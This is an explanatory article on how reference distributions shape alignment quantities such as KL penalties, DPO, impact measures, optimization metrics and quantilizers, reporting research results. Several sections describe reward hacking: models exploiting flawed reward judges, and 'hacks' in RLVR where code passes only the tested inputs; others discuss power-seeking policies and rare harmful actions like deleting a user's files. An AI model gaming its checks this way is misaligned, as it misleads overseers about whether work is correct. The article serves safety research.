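# Reference Distributions in AI Alignment: How KL Penalties, Impact Measures, Simplicity Priors and Optimization Metrics Depend on Them

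## What a reference distribution is and how to find it in a definition

A reference distribution is a probability distribution that someone picks as the standard for measuring something else. Several quantities in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, need such a standard: how far training has moved a model from where it began, how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, how simple a hypothesis is, and how strongly a process steers the world toward a goal. The value of each quantity depends on the standard as well as on the model, agent, hypothesis or process being measured, so a different standard can give a very different number.

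One can measure how much optimizing a room-tidying robot did by estimating the probability that the room would have been tidy without it, then taking the negative base-2 logarithm. If the owner puts that probability at 1 in 2,048, the robot did 11 bits of optimizing, because 2,048 is 2 to the power 11. If a housemate tidies up on half of all days, the probability is 1 in 2, and the same robot making the same movements did only 1 bit. The ten-bit difference comes entirely from the default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if no optimization took place.

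### Probabilities, bits and nats

A probability distribution assigns each possibility a probability from zero to one, and these probabilities sum to one. Its support is the set of possibilities with probability above zero. For a continuous quantity, such as length, the distribution is described by a density, which is probability per unit of length.

Researchers often work with logarithms of probabilities because they can then add the logarithms for independent events instead of multiplying the probabilities. An event with probability 1/8 counts for 3 bits and one with probability 1/4 counts for 2, so the two together count for 5 bits if they are independent. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and logarithms to base e (about 2.718) give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the robot's 11 bits are about 7.6 nats. Changing the unit rescales every figure by the same factor, which is harmless as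 long as numbers compared across papers are in the same unit.

In reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to the result, higher for results the designers prefer. For language models, the description can be simpler. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model as a distribution over whole sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reward as one number per sequence.

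### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same possibilities. For each possibility, we divide its probability under P by its probability under Q and take the logarithm. KL(P||Q) is the average of these logarithms, weighted by each possibility's probability under P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a trained model P responds to a request by answering half the time and asking for clarification half the time. The reference Q answers with probability 1/2, asks with probability 1/4 and refuses with probability 1/4. Answering contributes nothing to the divergence, since P and Q do it equally often and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Asking contributes 1/2 times the base-2 logarithm of 2, which is half a bit. Refusing contributes nothing because P never refuses, so the total divergence is half a bit.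 The table keeps P fixed and changes only the reference.

| Reference answers | Reference asks | Reference refuses | Divergence of P from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 bits (0.35 nats) |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 bits (0.41 nats) |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 bit (0.69 nats) |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | infinite |

The last row is infinite because P gives positive probability to a behavior outside the reference's support. The order of the two distributions matters too. With the reference in the first row, KL(P||Q) is half a bit but KL(Q||P) is infinite, since Q gives refusal a positive probability and P gives it zero. A KL penalty in training normally puts the trained model first. The model can therefore drop one of the reference's behaviors for a finite penalty, but the penalty becomes infinite if it acquires a behavior to which the reference gives probability zero.

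The penalty enters the training objective by subtraction. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the original model, where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the sequence with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. With the penalty, the best policy has a known form:

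π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward of sequence x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for an agent's whole trajectory rather than a single text. The formula multiplies each sequence's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference gives reply A 90% and reply B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 2.2 times β. The optimal policy then splits about evenly between them. If the reference had favored B by 90 to 10, the optimal policy would have produced B about 99% of the time with the same rewards and the same β.

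### Why counting is also a choice

Treating all possibilities alike still involves a choice of reference distribution, because the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization by the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and noted that for finitely many outcomes the measure could "just consist of counting them". If the list for the robot's room has two entries, tidy and untidy, the robot did 1 bit of optimization. If the room holds eleven objects and the list records whether each is in its place, there are 2,048 arrangements, only one of which is fully tidy, and the robot did 11 bits.

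The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because there is no list of outcomes, and "uniform" is incomplete unless we specify which quantity is uniform. Suppose a square has a side between 0 and 1. If every side length is equally likely, the chance that the side is below 1/2 is 1/2. If every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because a side below 1/2 means an area below 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the example of a factory that makes cubes, where uniform volume gives a third answer, 1/8, and higher powers of the side give infinitely many more.

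Sometimes nobody would dispute the list of equal possibilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prize is behind one of three doors, and a chance of 1/3 for each seems safe. In physics, the right list has sometimes been a real question. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the chance that both are in the same one. If we count labeled particles, there are four arrangements and the chance is 1/2. Bose–Einstein counting leaves out the labels, which gives three arrangements and a chance of 2/3. Fermi–Dirac counting also rules out sharing a state, which leaves one arrangement and a chance of zero. Photons follow the Bose–Einstein rule and electrons the Fermi–Dirac rule, and no one could have worked this out by reflecting on equal possibilities.

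Units can hide the same kind of choice. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is by averaging the negative logarithm of its probabilities. For a continuous quantity, the formula uses densities, which depend on the unit. A length spread evenly over one metre has a density of 1 per metre and an entropy of zero bits. In millimetres, the same distribution has a density of 1/1,000 per millimetre and an entropy of about 10 bits. In effect, the entropy compares the distribution with an unstated reference that gives equal weight to each unit of length.

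KL divergence does not have this defect. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The divergence of a uniform distribution over the first half metre from a uniform distribution over the whole metre is 1 bit in any unit. The divergence is therefore well defined once Q is chosen, but this doesn't determine which Q to choose. In the square example, with P uniform in side length between 0 and one half, the divergence is 1 bit if Q is uniform in side length and about 2.4 bits if Q is uniform in area.

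### Where the reference sits in four definitions

Four kinds of definition recur in alignment work, and each has its own place for the reference.

- KL penalty: expected reward − β · KL(π||π_ref). The reference is π_ref, typically the model as it was before this round of training.
- Impact measure: task reward − a multiple of the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. The reference is the baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed from a "no-op" action, meaning doing nothing.
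- Simplicity prior: weight of a hypothesis = 2^(−length of its shortest description). The reference is the universal machine, the computer or programming language in which one writes the description.
- Optimization in bits: −log p(an outcome at least this good). The reference is the default distribution p.

Only the first and last of these name a probability distribution outright. A baseline is often a single state or course of events, which amounts to a distribution with all its weight on one possibility. A universal machine determines a distribution less directly, by fixing the length of every description and therefore every weight. If a hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 20 on another, its weight before normalization is 1,024 times smaller on the second. Hibbard (2008) showed that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which is built on Turing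 machines (idealized computers), is unbiased only if one restricts which universal machine may be used.

### A procedure for finding it

Papers do not always label the reference, and readers can miss the phrase that contains it. The most visible sign is a ratio, or the difference you get by taking its logarithm. The term in the denominator, or after the minus sign, is a candidate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a given goal predicts its behavior, and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess so that the score is relative to random chance. The uniform guess is the reference, and it depends on which options are counted as separate.

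A reference distribution is easier to miss when it appears in a definition as an average, where it consists of what is averaged over and the weights used. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines a state's power in terms of the best value an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many reward functions, and notes that the result is sensitive to the distribution over those functions. In a simple case with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent with one option expects 1/2 and an agent with two expects 2/3, so the second option raises the expected value by a third. If each reward is instead 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the expected values are 0.01 and about 0.02, so the second option nearly doubles the expected value.

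A sum over all states is effectively an average with equal weights, so one definition can contain more than one reference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, and adds up the losses over all states. The baseline is the obvious reference, and the equal weighting of states is a second. The paper suggests giving each state its own weight as an extension.

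The words "default" and "random" deserve the same suspicion. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, which it interprets either as one's beliefs about the outcome if one does not act or as the result of some default action. These can differ. For example, a car ends up in different places depending on whether the driver does nothing or keeps to the lane.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that two agents can both be called "random" and still choose differently. In its example, simplified here to ten possible outcomes, an agent chooses between two situations. In the first, it rules out one outcome and then faces an even lottery over the other nine. In the second, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If a "random agent" values nine outcomes at 1 and one outcome, chosen at random, at 0, it prefers the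 first situation, where it can rule out the bad outcome for an expected value of 1 rather than 11/12. If it instead values one randomly chosen outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

If none of these signs appears, it often helps to look for the zero point, where there is no optimization. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer that takes a level of power, a goal and an initial distribution over states of the world. At zero power, it returns the initial distribution unchanged. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a parameter for optimization pressure, and lowering it holds the agent closer to a uniform distribution over policies. With a KL penalty, the zero point is the reference policy, which for a language model already produces fluent text. "Little optimization" therefore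 describes quite different behavior under a KL penalty than it does when the reference is uniform over policies. This method does not work for a simplicity prior, which has no zero point.

The last step is to replace the candidate with another one and see what changes. If nothing does, the candidate was only a convention, like the choice between bits and nats. Often only part of the result changes. For example, a better outcome scores more bits than a worse one under any default distribution that gives every outcome some probability, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. But the number of bits between them changes, so any claim that one system optimizes "twice as much" as another depends on which default distribution is used.

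After identifying the reference distribution, a reader can ask three questions about it: whether it came from data, a theory or a software default; how much the result would change under another reasonable choice; and whether anything justifies this choice over the alternatives. The last question is usually the hardest to answer. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the default distribution is basically "the entire problem", because knowing how likely an outcome is by default already requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

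## Choosing the reference policy for a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, we can calculate exactly what a different reference would do, because the best policy under the penalty has a formula. Written out, the training objective is

E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π||π_ref)

where E_π is the average over replies x drawn from the policy π.

### Deriving the optimal policy

The best policy is the one already given, π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, and the proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β · log Z. If we put this expression in place of r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

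β · log Z − β · KL(π||π*)

Z is a constant, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, when π equals π*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training (the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text).

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result so that it sums to one. Here π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, so a smaller β makes the reward stronger evidence. On this reading, the penalty not only guards against a faulty reward but also keeps the model from always producing the single best text, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

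On this view, someone choosing a reference is deciding how likely each reply should be before looking at the reward, rather than what the model should stay close to. The view does not determine those probabilities, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on practical settings. It also does not explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

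### Trading the reference for reward

Suppose a team replaces π_ref with another reference, π_ref′, and changes nothing else. For every policy π,

E_π[r] − β · KL(π||π_ref′) = E_π[r + β · log(π_ref′/π_ref)] − β · KL(π||π_ref)

Replacing π_ref with π_ref′ in the KL penalty has the same effect as keeping π_ref and adding β · log(π_ref′/π_ref) to the reward. This follows from writing log(π/π_ref′) as log(π/π_ref) − log(π_ref′/π_ref), averaging under π and multiplying by −β. A reply that is ten times as likely under the new reference as under the old one gets a bonus of 2.3β, and a reply that is a tenth as likely loses the same amount. The two references must have the same support, since otherwise the bonus can be infinite.

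The two sides are equal for every policy, not only the best one, so they describe the same optimization problem. A team that reviews every change to its reward function therefore has equal reason to review changes to its reference policy.

Nobody can work out the reward from behavior alone, because for any policy and any reference with the same support, the reward β · log(π/π_ref) makes that policy optimal. If a trained model rarely refuses requests, the reward may have penalized refusals, or the reference may already have rarely refused.

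Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, state that demonstrations do not in general separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without additional assumptions. Their method therefore requires the user to specify the reference. They tried two references on simulated robots, using the same demonstrations for both. One was uniform over actions, and the other was a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution from a network that they fixed in advance and did not fit to the expert.

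| Task | Uniform reference, share of expert's return | Gaussian reference, share of expert's return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 90% | 66% |
| Walker | 84% | 81% |
| Hopper | 83% | 94% |

With exact calculation, the choice of reference policy would not matter, as long as the same reference was used again to train a policy on the recovered reward. With real estimates, the choice did matter, and neither reference gave the best results on all three tasks.

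### An example with three replies

Suppose a model can give three replies with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The rewards multiply the replies' reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1. If the reference probabilities are 89%, 10% and 1%, the products are 0.89, 0.27 and 0.20. After rescaling, the optimal policy gives the replies probabilities of about 65%, 20% and 15%, so the reply with the highest reward is still the least likely.

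If the reference instead gives the three replies probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the products are 0.80, 0.27 and 2.01, and the optimal policy gives the third reply 65%. By the identity, switching references has the same effect as raising the third reply's reward from 3 to 5.3 and lowering the first's by about 0.1.

A smaller β makes the reward count for more, but it does not make the reference irrelevant.

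| β | Third reply, if the reference gives it 1% | Third reply, if the reference gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 32% |
| 1 | 15% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 96% |

In every row, the odds of the third reply against the first are about 11 times higher with the second reference, because β does not affect the reference's own odds. It does change how much reward is needed to offset them.

Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, so small differences per token add up. If two references differ by 0.05 nats per token, the difference over a 200-token reply is 10 nats, or a factor of about 22,000 in probability. With β = 0.1, switching between them has the same effect as changing that reply's reward by 1.

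### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

The reference policy is usually the model that RL starts from. Most often this is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which developers have trained on examples of good replies. It can also be the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text.

The argument for using the pretrained model as the reference is that it gives some probability to almost any behavior the designers might later want to reward. But it also gives probability to the kinds of offensive and false text it was trained on. Two replies with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference, so if the reward doesn't penalize some kind of bad reply, how often it appears depends on how likely it was under the pretrained model.

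An SFT model already puts more probability on well-formed answers, so training on the reward has to change it less. A penalty toward the SFT model also keeps training where the reward model, the network that predicts which replies people prefer, is most reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers sample pairs of replies from the initial model, have annotators compare them and train the reward model on the results. The reward model is therefore most accurate on replies like those. This argument favors whichever model produced the comparison data, so it doesn't favor a team's own SFT model if the team bought its comparisons from elsewhere.

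The objection to using the SFT model as the reference is that developers want to improve on that model, and a penalty for diverging from it can limit the improvement.

### The reference in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula derived above. Since the reward equals β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as an implicit reward and trains the model to give the preferred reply w more of it than the rejected reply l. The loss for a pair is −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and

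z = β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The loss is low when the ratio of w's probability to l's is much higher under the model than under the reference. This can happen even when the model still assigns l a higher probability than w.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this gap on an SFT version of Mistral 7B, using about 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. With β at 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%.

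Better ranking did not always mean better replies. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies with GPT-4's own, and the score is a win rate corrected for length. The model scored 7.6 before training, 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 12.4 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, peaked at 10.5 with β = 0.02. With β at half its best value, the first model lost almost half of its gain and the second scored lower than before training.

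Deleting π_ref from the DPO loss leaves the uniform distribution as an implicit reference. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortened loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Over a finite set of replies, entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which gives every possible string of tokens the same probability. In their test on Mistral 7B, this version scored 12.8 at its best β, against 16.3 for ordinary DPO, and its replies were about twice as long. The longer replies fit a uniform reference, which favors length because nearly all possible strings are long. They also tried using the reply's probability without the prompt as the reference, which scored 13.6.

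### Stronger models

If the reference is a prior, a better model might make a better prior. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same two models with DPO against references more capable than themselves. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6 on the benchmark and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.4. The table gives the score at the best β for each combination of model and reference.

| Model trained | Before DPO | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
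|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Mistral 7B did slightly worse with the strongest reference than with its own SFT model as the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base, and Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2. Two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule. Mistral 7B's final score was also just below that of the reference that helped it, so it may have gained mostly by imitating that reference rather than by learning from the preferences.

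The best β also changed, from 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference to 1.0 with the stronger reference that suited it. Comparing two references at one fixed β can therefore mislead, so a fair test has to tune β separately for each.

Another option is to fix the divergence instead of β. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RL from human feedback to language models set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This made runs with different random seeds comparable. Runs with different reference models are still not comparable, since a policy 10 nats from one reference may be very different from a policy 10 nats from another.

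### Distilled models

Knowledge distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Developers often distill first and then run preference training on the small model, using it as the reference, because this takes less compute than preference-training the large one. Cha and Cho (2025) argue for the opposite order in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation tends to keep common behaviors and lose rare ones, and a behavior missing from the reference is hard to bring back in preference training.

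Cha and Cho first tested this on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters. A broad model covered them with six, and a distilled model had only four or three. The reward was highest at one chosen cluster. They compared distilling the broad model before training on the reward with distilling it afterward, in 20 runs per setting. Training before distillation generally gave higher reward and put more samples on the chosen cluster, under two RL algorithms and under DPO.

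One illustration, which uses stronger distillation than the main experiments, shows why someone who reads only the distilled model's output could easily miss the loss. Samples from the distilled model were as plausible under the true distribution as the broad model's samples, with an average log density of −2.27 in both cases. But the distilled model gave true data an average log density of −2.96, compared with −2.01 for the broad model.

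Their second test used small language models from the SmolLM2 family, with 360 million parameters for the broad model and 135 million for the distilled one. Training first again gave higher reward. This is limited evidence about references, because the comparison changed the model size and the starting point for training as well as the reference. The reward also favored text that was likely under a third model, which Cha and Cho had deliberately concentrated on the broad model's most probable output, so the target was common text rather than a rare behavior that distillation had removed.

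They explain the mechanism by arguing that in RL the penalty on a good reply grows without limit as its reference probability goes to zero. This holds if the trained model's own probability of giving that reply stays fixed. But a model that starts as a copy of its reference gives the reply the same tiny probability, so the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the model learns to produce the reply.

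The argument about DPO has a similar gap. Cha and Cho consider a pair in which the reference gives the preferred reply a very low probability. They point out that z is then large even when the model gives both replies equal probability. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, has size β · σ(−z), so it nearly vanishes. Their calculation is correct for such a model, but training starts with the model equal to the reference. Both log ratios are then zero, so z is zero and σ(−z) is 1/2 for every pair, however rare the preferred reply. The gradient shrinks later, as the model's probabilities for the two replies become closer to equal.

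How much it fades depends on β. If the reference favors the rejected reply by 100 to 1, z is 4.6β at the tie. σ(−z) has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.39 for β = 0.1, to 0.04 for β = 0.7 (the value in the SmolLM2 runs), and to 0.01 for β = 1. So DPO learns from such a pair, but with a large β it almost stops learning before the model comes to prefer the better reply. Over whole replies, the reference's odds can be far more lopsided than 100 to 1. This would explain why the implicit reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment ranked so many more pairs correctly than the model did.

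The main remaining objection to distilled references is that they can make good replies too rare to sample. Suppose distillation lowers the probability of a good reply from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Raising it to any given level then adds another 6.9 nats to the penalty on that reply, which is only 0.69 of reward if β is 0.1. But the model now produces the reply only once in a million attempts, and RL cannot reinforce a reply it never samples. The penalty grows only logarithmically as a reply becomes rarer, but the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity.

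### Resetting the reference

A team can also periodically replace the reference with a snapshot of the current model during training. In theory, this has the same effect as lowering β. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply the original reference by exp(k · r/β), which in Bayesian terms counts the same evidence k times. The result is the optimum of a single run at β/k. In the example with three replies, the first round raises the third reply's probability from 1% to 15% and the second raises it to 71%, the same as one run at β = 0.5.

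Ackermann and colleagues, who prove this equivalence, found that it held for the proxy reward but not for the true one. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true judge, and the proxy was a separate reward model trained on its preferences. With resets, the share of the model's summaries that the true judge preferred to reference summaries rose from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, from 69% to 76% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. It stayed at about 82% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

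A matched comparison used Pythia 1B with resets of the reference policy at β = 0.3 and without resets at β = 0.06, which should give the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were roughly equal, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β on the same schedule also helped, but less.

The equivalence is between optima, but Ackermann and colleagues' explanation depends on the path training takes. When they continued a round after the proxy reward had leveled off, the policy settled into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters hardly changed the reward, and the proxy's errors on the policy's own replies fell. The next round then started from a policy whose replies the proxy scored more accurately, and the penalty kept training near that policy.

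The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference for only one of three model sizes. Resets in DPO changed summarization win rates by less than two points in either direction. The equivalence also implies a risk, because β/k approaches zero as k grows, leaving the model less and less tied to the original reference.

### Training without a penalty

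Some developers have dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for training agents (models that use tools over many steps) have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list Kimi K2 among the models that kept a penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

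One reason is that many of these systems get their reward from a check, such as whether an answer is correct, and such a check is harder to exploit than a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on grade-school math with rule-based rewards. The model reached 52% accuracy without a penalty and 44% with one, though they had not tuned β for this task. For the 1.5B model, the difference was half a percentage point.

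Another reason is that long tasks cause a different kind of drift. Agent training often runs text generation and learning as separate processes, so the policy that generated a sample can differ from the one that learns from it. In TMax, instability grew once tasks went past ten turns and did not appear below five. Newer methods therefore compare the current policy with the one that produced the samples, and ignore tokens whose probabilities under the two differ too much. The sampling policy is still a reference distribution, but it changes during training and doesn't keep the model near its original behavior.

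RL keeps the model close to its starting point because it begins there and learns from the model's own samples. Suppose a model solves a task by method A 30% of the time and by method B 3% of the time, and fails otherwise. If we filter out the failures and keep the proportions of the rest, the resulting policy uses A 91% of the time and B 9%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.1 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Training the model on demonstrations of B until it uses only B also produces a policy that always succeeds, but with a divergence of 3.5 nats. RL on the model's own samples resembles the filter, since it reinforces successes about as often as the model already produces them.

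Lambert reports evidence for this from *RL's Razor* (2026), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. They found that, among the policies that solve a new task, RL tends to find ones close to the original model in KL divergence. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. RL's whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from training on the model's own samples. Lambert also describes a study that tested visual navigation after a change in how directions were worded. RL raised accuracy from 81% to 92%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1%.

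This anchoring is only a tendency, and no β controls its strength. It also fails when the model finds replies that exploit flaws in the reward. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the rule-based check for correct answers with a small language model as judge, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. Penalizing large gradients instead, which needs no reference policy, raised it to 67.8%.

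## What a KL limit guarantees about rare bad actions

Developers often hope, reasonably, that a model that stays close to a safe reference policy will also be safe in its typical behavior. But a few rare actions, such as deleting a user's files, can do most of the harm. A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy caps the probability of any such action, and we can calculate the cap exactly.

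### The bound on a single event

Let E be an event, such as the model issuing a command that deletes files. The reference policy gives E probability q and the trained model gives it probability p. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(π||π_ref) = [p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q))] + p·KL(given E) + (1−p)·KL(given not E)

The bracket compares only how often E happens. The other two parts compare what the policies do when E happens and when it doesn't, and neither can be negative. If the total is at most K, it follows that

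p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ K

The bound can't be tightened, because a policy can make E more likely without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes within E or outside it, which makes the last two parts zero. The table shows the highest p that the bound allows.

| Reference probability q | K = 0.1 nats | K = 1 nat | K = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
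| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

Under a KL limit of 1 nat, an event that occurs in one in a million of the reference's replies can make up as much as 9.5% of the trained model's. A safer reference helps little, because making the event another million times rarer lowers this cap only to 4.3%. The cap is zero only if the reference never produces the event. To keep a one-in-a-million event below 1 in 10,000, a team would have to hold the divergence to about 0.0004 nats, which leaves almost no room for training to change anything.

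These are worst cases, in which the model uses its whole divergence to make the bad event more likely. The optimal policy under a KL penalty does this only if the reward favors the event. Even then, it multiplies the event's odds by at most exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. If Δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 2.2%. Halving β squares the factor, which is enough to raise the probability above 99%.

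Using the bound also requires knowing q, which is hard to measure for rare events. If a team samples 3,000 replies from the reference and sees no bad ones, it can be 95% confident only that q is below about 1 in 1,000. A KL limit of 1 nat then guarantees only that the trained model's rate of bad replies is below about 22%. Showing in the same way that q is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no bad replies.

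### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a bound of this kind to study training on automatic checks. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest, but it sometimes passes a wrong answer, such as code that works only on the inputs in the tests. They call such an answer a hack.

Suppose training starts at the reference policy, which passes the check a fraction a of the time. Under exact gradient ascent, reward minus β times the divergence K never falls, so the pass rate must rise by at least βK. Since the pass rate cannot exceed 1, K is at most (1−a)/β. Moya and colleagues then apply Pinsker's inequality, by which no event's probability can change by more than √(K/2).

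Pinsker's inequality is simple but loose for rare events. If the reference passes 40% of the time and β is 1, the divergence is at most 0.6 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of a hack to rise by up to 55 percentage points. If the reference hacks once in a million answers, the exact bound limits that probability to 6%. With β at 0.1, the divergence can reach 6 nats, so Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing, and the exact bound for the same reference rises to 48%.

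Moya and colleagues stress that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. The accepted answers could be labeled in two ways, such that every answer that is correct under one labeling is a hack under the other. The verifier, the reference and the whole course of training would be the same under both labelings, so any update that reduces hacks under one reduces correct answers under the other. No penalty computed only from the policy, the reference and the verifier can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers. The penalty can even do harm. In one of their examples, the current policy favors the correct answer more strongly than the reference does, so a related penalty that restores the reference's odds makes the wrong answer more common.

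To fix this, they audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to correct the training updates. In experiments with small decision problems and a language model, this reduced hacks and raised correctness, which no choice of reference could have guaranteed.

### Quantilizers

The KL bound is weak because it limits an average of logarithms. A policy can make one action 100,000 times as likely and pay little for it, provided the action remains fairly rare. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the ratio for every action separately. It works as follows:

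1. Choose a reference distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected proxy reward.
3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where they make up a fraction f of the reference's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

The last step multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/f, so no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference. If every action has some hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times that of the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 10% quantilizer and a 1% quantilizer, whose expected costs are at most 10 and 100 times that of the reference. No strategy with the same cap on every action achieves a higher expected proxy reward, because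 the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

Suppose a shop wants higher sales and takes its managers' usual behavior as the reference. The managers leave prices alone 60% of the time (proxy reward 0), offer a small discount 30% of the time (2), run an honest advertisement 9.9% of the time (5) and run a fraudulent one 0.1% of the time (20). The fraudulent advertisement also causes harm of 100 that the proxy leaves out.

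| Fraction f | Chance of fraud | Expected proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the reference) | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 5.2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.5 | 10 | −3.5 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 20 | 100 | −80 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the net value peaks and then collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, raises the objection that lowering f seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. In the example, choosing f well requires knowing how often managers commit fraud and what it costs, and the proxy includes neither.

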